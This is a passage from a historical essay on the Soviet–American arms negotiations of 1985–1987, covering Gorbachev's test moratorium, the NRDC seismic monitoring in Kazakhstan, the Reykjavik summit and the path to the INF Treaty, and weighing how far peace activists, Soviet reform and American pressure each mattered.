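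Velikhov had some influence even before Gorbachev took power. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he described speaking to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev about weapons in space, after which Andropov declared a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons tests in August 1983. The Reagan administration did not reciprocate, but Congress cut off money for American tests. Velikhov was describing his own success, and the Soviet Union gave up little because it already had such a weapon. But if his account is right, scientists could win a limited concession from a leadership that had not begun to reform.

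Evangelista attributes the influence of a few scientists to the centralisation of the Soviet state. Outsiders had very few ways to influence policy, but one well-placed adviser who persuaded the top leader could change it quickly. After Soviet politics opened up in 1989, the same campaigners found it easier to argue their case but harder to get it adopted. American politics worked more like the later Soviet system, and a million people could march in New York without changing the president's policy on testing.

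Evangelista credits the transnational disarmament movement with the idea for the moratorium and, above all, with its continuation after Washington refused to join. The historian Vladislav Zubok quotes this finding in the Boston Review and largely accepts it. The claim about the idea is the weaker of the two, because Nikita Khrushchev had stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in 1958 and Gorbachev did not need foreigners to tell him he could do the same. TASS also had a motive to credit an American peace group, since Moscow wanted Western activists to pressure Reagan.

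The extensions are harder to explain as propaganda. Gorbachev could have resumed testing in January 1986 and blamed the Americans. Instead he kept the halt going for more than a year while the United States tested. The arguments for patience came largely from the scientists. According to *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986), about 120 of them met in Moscow in July 1986 to discuss what the Soviet Union should do if Reagan still refused a ban when the moratorium ran out. Gorbachev received them and extended the halt the next month. Zubok thinks he was partly using his Western contacts to win over the "freeze" audience, but was also sincerely looking for allies. Both motives would have made him value the movement's good opinion.

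Von Hippel also gives the marches an indirect role. He believes that Soviet officials had seen the United States as a country run by its military-industrial complex, and that the freeze campaign persuaded Gorbachev's circle that it also had an opposing force they could work with. This is a participant's impression, but it at least suggests how a movement that failed to stop the missiles in 1983 could still have affected Soviet thinking two years later.

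### The seismologists in Kazakhstan

American officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov responded when he met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985. He proposed an independent monitoring laboratory that private donors would fund and that would not need any government's permission.

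Von Hippel found three possible Western partners. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. The third was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist, Thomas Cochran, had been working on his own monitoring plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed seismic stations around both countries' test sites, and Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman within days. The NRDC raised a million dollars from American foundations. Its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026).

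Their instruments addressed an objection from opponents of a test ban, who argued that the Soviet Union could hide a test by waiting for an earthquake and exploding a bomb while the ground was still shaking. At the July forum von Hippel showed Gorbachev why this would be difficult. On 14 September 1979 a Norwegian seismic array had recorded a distant earthquake and a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, at almost the same time. The earthquake masked the explosion between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz its signal was weaker and the test appeared as a sharp spike. The NRDC's team therefore chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies, and stations close to the test site would make small explosions easier to detect.

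The project almost stopped at the last moment. According to von Hippel, Velikhov told him that Gorbachev had asked the Politburo about it, that hardliners had strongly objected to letting foreigners in, and that Gorbachev had then suggested dropping the idea. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The anecdote is second-hand and perhaps too neat to be entirely true. Von Hippel and colleagues also write that Velikhov sought government approval before he signed, so he must have had permission from somebody. But if the story is even roughly true, Gorbachev's reforming instincts would not have been enough to open the test site. He also needed an adviser who was willing to act before he had decided, and an American group that could raise money and ship equipment within two months.

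The NRDC also needed American cooperation, which it got without Reagan deciding to support the project. Evangelista found that middle- and low-level officials handled most requests under their ordinary rules. Export licences for sensitive equipment were fairly easy to get, but visas for Soviet scientists caused trouble. The Soviet team did not reach Nevada until two years later.

### The General Staff's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

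The movement had much less to do with Gorbachev's most famous proposal. On 14 January 1986 he sent Reagan a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and published it the next day without waiting for an answer. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990 by freezing their arsenals, and the nuclear powers would then give up their tactical weapons. From 1995 they would destroy all their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan depended on a ban on weapons in space, which would have required Reagan to give up the main purpose of SDI.

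Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet General Staff wrote the 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, though a reader at the time might well have attributed it to peace activists or Gorbachev's reforming advisers. Akhromeyev, the chief of staff, had a few officers prepare it in secret from the spring of 1985, and a draft was nearly ready by midsummer. They held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan at Geneva in November and learned that the president also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

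The officers had military reasons. Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had tested the Soviet plan for a war in Europe, which required armies to advance 150 kilometres a day. On a nuclear battlefield they could not have managed even 50, and most of the soldiers would have died of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s the planners had concluded that nuclear weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Abolishing them would preserve that advantage and remove the Pershing II. Viktor Starodubov, a general who worked on arms control, later wrote that Akhromeyev had this advantage in mind in case the Americans accepted.

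The plan's drafters thought it had almost no chance of being accepted, but that offering it would win propaganda points and strengthen their negotiating position. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, compares their attitude with that of the Americans who devised the zero option in 1981. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. Grachev argues that by adopting his own generals' proposal, Gorbachev trapped them into supporting deep cuts they might otherwise have resisted.

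This fits poorly with the movement explanation, since the studies behind the plan predated the marches and the people who wrote it had no sympathy with Western protesters. It also complicates the Soviet-reform explanation. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign-policy assistant that February, came to distrust the plan because of its origins. The reformers' contribution was Gorbachev's decision to treat a bargaining position as a real aim.

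Public opinion had more effect on the American reply. The Soviet embassy printed the plan as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, as von Hippel notes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026). Reagan wrote in his diary on 15 January that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." His advisers disagreed. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), Weinberger wanted no change in American terms, while Shultz privately argued for a detailed counter-plan that included some concessions to Soviet worries about SDI. At a meeting on 3 February, they all agreed on a middle course of restating the plan in American terms and making a new offer only on INF missiles. Treasury Secretary James Baker supported it partly because the two governments were competing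 for world opinion.

Almost every allied government opposed Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and Margaret Thatcher called it dangerous. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, was the exception. In his reply of 22 February, Reagan praised Gorbachev's goal but changed American terms only on INF missiles, which he proposed to eliminate worldwide by the end of 1989. This was the part of the plan closest to Reagan's own zero option, which protest had helped to produce. The zero option now gave the two leaders something to negotiate about.

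Gorbachev thought Washington had dismissed him. On 4 April he asked visiting American congressmen why, if his proposals were propaganda, nobody tested him by accepting them. He also told them he would drop the old demand to count British and French nuclear weapons. This was a real concession on INF missiles, and Soviet negotiators confirmed it at the Reykjavik summit in October.

### The economy, Chernobyl and inspection

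Private Soviet records show that Gorbachev had reasons to end the arms race that did not depend on Western activists. Three days after Gorbachev published the abolition plan, Chernyaev wrote in his diary that he seemed determined to end the competition no matter what. Chernyaev gave two reasons: nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely, and the country could not recover while it carried the burden of the arms race. The Soviet-reform explanation predicts this kind of record.

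According to Zubok, the reformers believed that Brezhnev's pursuit of equality with the United States had crowded out civilian industry and kept living standards low. Even future opponents of Gorbachev's domestic reforms, such as Yegor Ligachev, supported nuclear disarmament. Before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that the country would lose another round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities."

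That remark also fits the strength explanation, because American spending had helped create the prospect of another round of the arms race. But economic pressure was not yet forcing the Soviet Union to disarm. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev assured the Politburo that he would not touch the defence budget, and Zubok dates serious budgetary pressure to the end of 1988. Soviet designers also thought they could counter SDI for about a tenth of what the Americans would spend on it. Dobrynin, who had watched American policy from Washington since 1962, believed that Reagan's hostility had mostly made Soviet leaders more stubborn.

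The economy explains why Gorbachev wanted relief from military spending better than it explains why he sought it through a test ban. Stopping a dozen or so underground explosions a year cannot have saved much relative to the Soviet military budget. He might have started by cutting tanks, which were far more expensive. But he could announce a test ban overnight, the scientists around him favoured it, and a large Western public already wanted one. So the economic motive and the movement's influence are compatible.

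On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. Fallout spread over large areas, and the government had to mobilise troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded older officials of the Second World War. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said that the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Soviet newspapers and broadcasters began to discuss nuclear dangers seriously for the first time. Gorbachev told Richard Nixon, the former American president, that a weaker country could ruin a stronger one by exploding its bombs on its own territory and letting the fallout spread.

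Chernobyl cannot have caused the moratorium or the abolition plan, which came before it, but it could plausibly have influenced what followed. Evangelista thinks the accident probably affected Gorbachev's decisions to extend the moratorium and support the seismic monitoring. Zubok argues that the accident discredited official secrecy, which had been a large part of the Soviet case against inspection.

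In September 1986, at 35-state talks in Stockholm on military activity in Europe, Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces. Earlier Soviet leaders had regarded such inspections as legalized spying. Akhromeyev and other commanders resisted but gave way under pressure from the political leadership. Zubok calls the agreement essential preparation for the INF Treaty, which could not have worked without inspectors at missile bases.

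But Gorbachev had been moving towards inspection before Chernobyl. Velikhov had suggested foreign monitors six months earlier, and Gorbachev told the American congressmen on 4 April that he would accept any form of oversight. The accident therefore seems to have weakened opposition to a policy he already favoured. By the time of the Stockholm agreement, the American seismologists had been in Kazakhstan for two months, and Soviet officials could see that their presence had done no harm. It is much harder to say whether this swayed anyone on the Politburo.

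### Why the moratorium went unanswered

By the summer of 1986, the conditional explanation's requirements for a test ban seemed to have been met. Soviet policy had changed, the freeze campaign had made a ban popular, and independent scientists were watching the Soviet test site, but Reagan still refused to agree to a ban.

Reagan's main reason was that he wanted to test nuclear weapons. Looking back on the dispute, the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reported that the administration was building a new generation of strategic weapons and thought it needed nuclear explosions to develop them. A December 1985 newspaper report (Papers Past, 1985) reported Reagan as saying that the United States had to carry out tests that the Soviet Union had already done. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* called the moratorium a political stunt that began only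 after Moscow had finished its tests for 1985.

The published figures give this only limited support. The US Energy Department counted 9 Soviet and 14 American tests in 1983, and 17 Soviet and 12 American tests in 1984, or 26 each over the two years. The count leaves out explosions too small for seismographs to detect, and equal numbers do not prove that the two weapons programmes had reached the same point. Still, the timing plainly suited Moscow. Bidgood and Revill, who compare the moratorium with two American initiatives of 1969 and 1991, suggest that a unilateral step is more likely to bring a response when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. They also advise states to choose steps that involve a sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. Gorbachev could resume testing at any time, and he did so in February 1987.

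Officials also said that nobody could verify a ban. They had some grounds for caution, since opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Von Hippel and colleagues consider that figure exaggerated. Reagan invited Soviet observers to the Nevada test site as a confidence-building measure, but Moscow did not accept.

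The arrival of American seismologists in Kazakhstan did not soften the administration's position, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said simply that a halt to testing was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Several of those allies had told American envoys in February that they were uneasy about Washington's opposition to a test ban.

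Congress was much more responsive. On 26 February 1986 the House of Representatives voted 258 to 158 to reject a Republican proposal that test-ban talks begin only after substantial cuts in nuclear weapons (Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 466*). The House and the Republican-controlled Senate both passed resolutions that year urging Reagan to reopen negotiations on a complete ban, but he was free to ignore them, as he had been with the freeze resolution of 1983.

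So on 8 August the House voted 234 to 155 to amend the defence authorisation bill and bar American tests of more than one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union did the same and accepted stricter verification. Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* gives the length of the ban as one year, while the LCV's *Nuclear Test Ban*, an environmental lobby's record of the vote, gives nine months. The House dropped the measure in October, just before the Reykjavik summit.

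The seismologists' work helped the measure's supporters. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop in May, worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey, and Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House chamber. Von Hippel says the project had a huge impact on Congress. The February vote suggests a smaller one, because 258 members had opposed delaying test-ban talks months before the instruments arrived. Monitoring probably did more to persuade members that they could responsibly legislate a halt to testing than to make them want one.

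The Senate would not go that far, and the House alone could not force the president to stop testing. The movement therefore lacked the votes it needed, even with a majority in one chamber and a cooperative government in Moscow. One could object that Moscow had not changed enough by 1986, or that American officials did not yet believe it had. Disbelief certainly played a part in Washington's response to the abolition plan. It explains less about the test ban, because the administration said it needed to test for reasons that a sincere Soviet halt would not have removed.

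The 1958 test moratorium supports this reading. Although Khrushchev was less conciliatory than Gorbachev, the Eisenhower administration joined his test halt after five months and began negotiations that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Reagan opposed a test ban but had been publicly committed to eliminating INF missiles since 1981, so a Soviet concession on those missiles would be much harder for him to refuse.

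The House voted for a ban again in 1987, by 234 to 187, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991. A year later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Congress passed a law to phase out American tests, and President George Bush signed it.

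## October 1986: the Reykjavik summit

By the summer of 1986 the arms talks in Geneva had stalled, and Gorbachev had little to show for his concessions. On holiday in the Crimea that August, he decided to ask Reagan for a quick meeting in Iceland or London, before the full summit planned for the United States. Reagan chose Iceland. They met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, settled the main terms of an INF agreement, briefly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, and left without signing anything.

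Reagan would come only if Moscow freed Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist it had accused of spying, and responded to a list of dissidents. Gorbachev accepted. He told colleagues that it would be very useful if they could manage to hold the meeting, according to Chernyaev's *Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986).

### Gorbachev's case for concessions

Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats wrote the first Soviet negotiating plan. Chernyaev told Gorbachev it was too timid, as Holloway recounts in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. Chernyaev wanted an offer bold enough to stun Reagan, starting with halving strategic weapons, then removing all medium-range missiles from Europe and leaving British and French forces out of the count. Gorbachev took most of this advice. But at Reykjavik he linked missile defence to cuts in strategic weapons, which Chernyaev had advised him not to do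 at the outset.

Gorbachev defended the concessions before the Politburo by arguing that the alternative was a new arms race, which the Soviet Union would lose. He said that if Soviet negotiators refused to give way on particular points, even very important ones, they would lose the main thing. He warned, in a passage Zubok quotes in the Boston Review, that Japan and West Germany might soon add their resources to America's.

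On 8 October Gorbachev told the Politburo that it had to make concessions on medium-range missiles. Gromyko objected to a complete reversal but admitted that deploying the SS-20 had been a major error, according to notes published by Der Spiegel and quoted by National Review. Gromyko's opinion had caused Schmidt's compromise to fail in 1979.

Gorbachev was worried about a future arms race. CIA analysts judged in *Gorbachev's Position on the Eve of the Summit* (1986) that he wanted a deal partly to help his long-term economic plans but was under little immediate pressure to reach one.

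Washington did not expect such a large offer. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) shows that Shultz's staff hoped at best for a compromise on the number of strategic warheads. A Soviet specialist at the National Security Council predicted that Gorbachev would be coy.

### The offers

Gorbachev presented his proposals on the first morning, and the two sides bargained over them until the following evening. The table draws on the American records, beginning with the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986).

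| Subject | Gorbachev's opening offer | Position by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic weapons | A cut of half, including the heavy missiles that worried Washington most | Agreed in outline |
| INF missiles in Europe | None on either side, with British and French weapons left out | Agreed |
| INF missiles elsewhere | Later talks about Soviet missiles in Asia | Agreed: 100 Soviet warheads in Asia and 100 American ones on American territory |
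| Missiles with ranges under 1,000 km | A freeze, then talks | Agreed in outline |
| Nuclear tests | Talks on a complete ban, with testing allowed in the meantime | Not agreed |
| Missile defence | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and tests of space weapons only in laboratories | Ten years agreed, laboratory limit refused |

The INF terms took three sessions to settle. Reagan liked the idea of removing the missiles from Europe but would not leave the Soviet force in Asia untouched, because the SS-20 was mobile and Moscow could bring it back within range. He proposed that each side have 100 warheads in Europe and 100 outside it. Gorbachev asked whether he would accept zero in Europe if they found a solution for Asia, and Reagan said yes.

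On the second morning Gorbachev accepted the American figure for Asia and kept zero for Europe. This would have left the Soviet Union with about 33 SS-20s, at three warheads per missile. He complained that he was giving up his own missiles while Britain and France kept theirs. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan agreed to the terms, and Gorbachev asked when the Americans would start making concessions of their own.

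### The dispute over laboratories

Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine SDI testing to the laboratory for ten years while both sides got rid of their strategic weapons. He feared that it would otherwise use those years to prepare a defence against whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited both countries' missile defences, but the two governments disagreed about how much testing it allowed. Reagan's administration read it as permitting SDI tests outside the laboratory.

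On the last afternoon the two sides exchanged drafts with the same timetable. Under both, each country would halve its strategic weapons by the end of 1991 and complete a second stage of cuts by the end of 1996. The Soviet draft abolished all remaining strategic weapons in the second stage, but the American draft abolished only ballistic missiles, so both countries would have kept their bombers. Gorbachev objected that the two stages should cover the same weapons.

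Reagan replied that he had misunderstood what the Soviets wanted and that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva write the agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. Gorbachev agreed, then went back to the ABM Treaty and insisted on the word "laboratory".

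Reagan refused. He said that researchers eventually had to test their work outdoors, and that the world would need a defence in case a madman built nuclear weapons again. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev could not take the offer seriously from a government that would not sell him oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, and Gorbachev replied that it was a matter of principle. According to the writer Christopher Klein, Reagan wrote in his diary that the price was high but he would not sell.

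The Soviet transcripts, published in Moscow in 1993, match the American ones closely. Savranskaya and Blanton found differences of wording and detail but no direct contradictions. Only the Soviet version has Reagan telling Gorbachev at the end that he thought Gorbachev had not wanted an agreement anyway.

Two days later, according to the State Department, National Security Council staff prepared talking points crediting SDI with bringing Moscow back to the negotiating table and making it serious about deep cuts. SDI did give Gorbachev a reason to offer major concessions at Reykjavik, but he wanted limits on the programme in return, and Reagan's refusal prevented an agreement.

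### What House Democrats gave up

In August, the House had passed a one-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Just before the summit, House Democrats gave up that limit and other arms control measures to avoid constraining the president while he was negotiating.

In return they got a promise about two treaties that the Senate had never approved. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Reagan told Congress that he would submit both for ratification early in 1987. If Moscow had not accepted better verification by then, he would ask the Senate to keep the treaties from taking effect until he could certify that the United States was able to verify them.

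This was a poor exchange for anyone who wanted to stop nuclear testing. Both governments already accepted the 150-kiloton limit. According to a Soviet staff paper that Holloway published, that limit let them develop warheads of up to 600 kilotons, while a one-kiloton limit would have made it impossible to develop any thermonuclear weapon. Still, the Senate had never accepted the House's limit, so the Democrats gave up a bargaining position rather than a law.

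The prospect of negotiations had persuaded Reagan's opponents in Congress to step back, and on the first afternoon of the summit he presented their silence to Gorbachev as support. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan told Gorbachev about his promise and said that the congressional leadership supported his approach. He added that Gorbachev should be under no illusion that Americans were divided on nuclear testing, and that he did not foresee either a moratorium or a complete test ban. The exchange shows how the summit weakened the pressure on Reagan at home.

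Gorbachev was also giving the test ban lower priority. On 4 October he had told his staff to put strategic weapons first, ahead of testing, and at Reykjavik he offered to let both sides keep testing while they negotiated. So the freeze campaign's most practical demand lost support in both Washington and Moscow within about a week.

The summit's collapse did not immediately revive the pressure on Reagan. Newspaper articles listed in the Congressional Record's *Reykjavik, Iceland* reported in mid-October that polls showed broad public support for his stance. One headline suggested that a White House publicity blitz had worked.

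### Public opinion as a motive and as a weapon

Both leaders talked about opinion at home during the final session. Reagan said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI and that right-wing critics and journalists were "kicking his brains out". He said that accepting the laboratory limit would badly hurt him politically. The pressure he described came from people who distrusted arms control, not from the peace movement. Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to cut missiles while the Americans tested weapons in space. He also told Reagan that people all over the world would cheer an agreement, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

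These remarks are weak evidence of what either man feared, because negotiators often claim political trouble at home to win a concession. Reagan's claim is easier to believe, since to keep his promise on SDI he gave up an agreement he plainly wanted. But he also believed in the programme, so he might have refused the agreement no matter what his critics thought.

The Politburo was franker when it met on 14 October. Gorbachev said that an agreement would have made it easier to develop the Soviet economy and society, "and this is the main thing". This is the motive that the Soviet-reform explanation predicts. He mentioned Western opinion mostly when discussing what Moscow should do now that the talks had failed. He reminded his colleagues that they had gone to Reykjavik either to reach an agreement or to expose the American position. He said the failure had opened up "a whole wide field of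 possibilities" among anti-war movements and in neutral countries, and that Soviet propaganda should become more aggressive.

The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) makes it hard to present this as sympathy for the protesters. Gorbachev also told the meeting that pacifism must not spread to the armed forces or the defence industry. KGB head Viktor Chebrikov listed pacifists among the people at home who doubted Soviet policy. Gromyko looked forward to criticism of Reagan hurting the Republicans in the coming elections.

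Opinion could also affect what Moscow was willing to offer. The staff paper that Holloway published discussed how the Soviet Union might resume nuclear tests after its moratorium, and suggested accepting a lower cap on the size of the explosions to soften the reaction of world opinion. The cap would have been real, even though it was proposed for the sake of appearances. Gorbachev told the Politburo that his offer on medium-range missiles was very attractive to Europeans. He may have valued that mainly for propaganda, but he could exploit the missiles' unpopularity only by offering to remove his own.

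Relations then worsened. The United States expelled Soviet diplomats, and at an angry meeting on 22 October Gorbachev withdrew 250 Soviet employees from the American embassy in Moscow, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting of Politburo of CPSU* (1986). He told his colleagues to expect nothing constructive from Washington and to concentrate for now on scoring propaganda points.

Eight days later, however, the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow SDI tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. Gromyko considered this a serious concession. The old position already let the Soviet leaders blame Reagan, so they would have had little reason to make the concession if blaming him were their only aim. Shultz refused to discuss the new position when he met Shevardnadze in Vienna in November.

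### Whether an INF agreement was available

Zubok argues that the summit would have succeeded if Gorbachev had proposed only talks on INF missiles. The American record of the second morning strongly supports this. Reagan had accepted the numbers, and he told Gorbachev that they should not be linked to missile defence. When Shultz said that it should be possible to write a joint statement on INF missiles, Gorbachev nodded. But he and Shevardnadze then insisted that the Soviet proposals were a package from which the Americans could not pick individual parts.

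The two leaders could not have signed a finished treaty that weekend because their negotiators still had to work out inspections, how long the agreement would last and what to do about shorter-range missiles. Reagan said the experts who had worked through the night thought they could handle these questions in later talks.

A harder objection is that Gorbachev might not have offered such good terms for an INF agreement alone. He made his concession on missiles in Asia when he was hoping for progress on the ABM Treaty. Without that hope, he might have held out for more missiles or gone back to demanding that British and French weapons be counted.

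The Politburo also limited Gorbachev's freedom. Holloway thinks he probably could not go beyond the negotiating points it had approved, while the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* says he had some leeway. But according to Zubok, Gorbachev himself had persuaded the civilian and military leadership to adopt the package. That summer a group of Soviet military experts had proposed talks on eliminating both the Pershing II and the SS-20, and he had promised to support them against opponents in the military. He could probably have taken a separate INF proposal to Reykjavik if he had wanted to.

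The two sides could therefore very likely have reached an agreement in principle, though a more modest one than the 1987 treaty. Each side would have kept 100 warheads, and the shorter-range missiles would have stayed in place while talks continued. The plan to abolish all nuclear weapons was much more fragile. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff soon warned that giving up even ballistic missiles alone would require large increases in conventional military spending. Reagan's written instructions for following up the summit left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing nuclear weapons.

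Western opinion may even have made a separate INF agreement less attractive to Moscow. Yegor Ligachev told the Politburo on 14 October that he had at first wondered why they could not take the medium-range missiles out of the package. He decided against it because "Europe would slip away". He probably meant that once Europeans were rid of the missiles, they would have less reason to press Washington over SDI. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry, said a separate agreement had at first looked attractive to him too.

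Both men were speaking after the talks had failed and were defending their leader's decision, so their reasoning may not have been his. But if Gorbachev thought the same way, Western hostility to the missiles made their removal a popular offer that Reagan could hardly refuse, but also tempted Moscow to demand more in return. The conditional explanation must therefore include more than a reforming leader in Moscow and a public that wanted the missiles gone, since both were present in October 1986. Gorbachev also had to accept an INF agreement without limits on SDI. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Akhromeyev was still telling American visitors after the summit that Moscow would move ahead only on the basis of the package. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987.

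## 1987: how the INF Treaty was reached

At the end of February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to SDI. Over the following months he gave up missiles that the Geneva talks had not originally covered, agreed to let inspectors into Soviet bases and overruled his own generals. Western governments had less to concede, but they had to accept an outcome that several had endorsed without wanting.

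### Why Gorbachev dropped the package

The package had achieved nothing since Reykjavik. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that Moscow had taken "a major step backward" by linking every arms issue in order to kill SDI. In the first week of February, Henry Kissinger and other former American officials visited Moscow with the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute. They told Akhromeyev that the two sides would make no progress unless they negotiated each issue separately, according to the National Security Archive.

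The physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, made a similar argument that month at an international forum in Moscow called "For a Nuclear-Free World, for the Survival of Humanity". Gorbachev had recently let him return from internal exile. Sakharov wanted rapid progress on disarmament, even if that meant a separate INF agreement. The writer Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with ending the Soviet attachment to the package. Savranskaya and Blanton are more doubtful, because Gorbachev's internal papers suggest that other people influenced the decision.

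They point above all to Alexander Yakovlev, one of the leading reformers around Gorbachev. On 25 February he sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about the American visitors, in which he wrote mainly about American politics and surprisingly little about Soviet security. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and the right was strong in his party. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons before Reagan left office, he needed to make a major new offer soon. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was about to end its eighteen-month halt to nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a dramatic announcement could make up for the damage.

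The Politburo met the next day, 26 February, as the Soviet Union carried out its first test. Gorbachev said the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end, according to notes that the Gorbachev Foundation has published in Russian. Gromyko asked whether they might detach the SS-20 from the package, arguing that it would take too much intelligence for America to accept a comprehensive agreement. Ligachev said this would not weaken Soviet defences and would gain the country a good deal in public opinion. Shevardnadze wanted something to compensate for the new tests, which he thought would weaken trust however the government justified them. Gorbachev then concluded that they should untie the package.

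In another version of Chernyaev's notes on the meeting, which Wittner quotes in translation in the Boston Review, Gorbachev calls the announcement "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". This sentence has become important evidence for the movement explanation. Wittner also writes that Gorbachev was acting on the advice of antinuclear activists.

The National Security Archive's fuller translation shows that Gorbachev had just said the renewed tests were working against the Soviet Union, and that he went on to say the announcement would soften the reaction to them. So the public opinion he had in mind was at least partly anger at something his own government had done that day. The wording is also uncertain, because Chernyaev was taking notes, not making a transcript, and the Foundation's printed edition does not include the sentence.

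Still, the case for public opinion as a motive does not depend on this sentence. Yakovlev had raised public opinion the day before, and in the printed edition, Ligachev and Shevardnadze both raise it at the meeting. We can be fairly confident that Soviet leaders cared about Western opinion and that this affected when they acted.

It is much harder to show that opinion decided the matter, and Ligachev's own record is a good reason for doubt. In October he had defended keeping the package together because "Europe would slip away" if Moscow gave up the missiles separately. Four months later he thought that giving them up separately would win Europeans over. He was concerned about Western opinion both times, but his conclusion reversed after the package had failed, Reagan had become weaker and the Soviet Union had started testing again.

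The movement had a clearer influence through the test moratorium, which Western scientists had encouraged Gorbachev to begin and extend. By 1987 he could not end it without embarrassment. Velikhov told the Politburo that the decision to end it had put his new international foundation in a difficult position. The foundation had won support from the Carnegie, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, and people were now demanding that it condemn the Soviet tests. Activists had helped to create an expectation of Soviet restraint, and Gorbachev felt he had to offer something when he resumed testing.

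Other motives explain why Gorbachev was willing to make this particular offer. He was less afraid of SDI than he had been at Reykjavik, partly because Velikhov and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, did not believe it would work. He had suggested to the Politburo in March 1986 that they stop fearing it, but took almost a year to act on this himself.

He also wanted the Pershing II gone. He told Lifflander (2012), in *25 Years On, Gorbachev Recalls Nuclear Milestone*, that deploying the SS-20 had been a mistake because it had let the Americans put missiles within five minutes of Moscow. This gave him a strong reason to want an INF agreement, as the strength explanation predicts. But the Pershing II had threatened Moscow just as much in October, when he turned down a separate agreement, so that threat cannot explain why he changed his mind in February.

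### Why Washington could not disown its offer

Gorbachev had suggested making the announcement in mid-March. He made it on 28 February instead, and the United States presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 4 March, according to a CIA chronology.

Washington had little choice about negotiating. It had been publicly committed to the zero option since 1981, when protest in Europe helped persuade Reagan to propose it, and throughout the fight over deployment it had told Europeans that it would gladly give up the missiles if Moscow did the same. Shultz later wrote that going back on this would have been "political dynamite". He was defending a treaty he had helped to negotiate, but Thatcher's behaviour supports his claim. She admitted that she had always disliked the zero option and had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept", which she could not easily say in public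 in 1987.

Reagan probably did not need the pressure. He had wanted for years to get rid of nuclear weapons, and after Iran-Contra he also needed a success. The old promise mattered more for people who had supported it to get the missiles deployed. In September Weinberger proposed that the United States keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads, and Reagan overruled him.

This is the strongest evidence that the protests of the early 1980s affected the treaty. They failed to stop the missiles, but they led Western governments to make a promise that was hard to break once a Soviet leader accepted it. Reagan had made no such promise on nuclear testing. Yet the promise had no effect for five years, because Moscow would not accept it.

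### The April talks and the Oka

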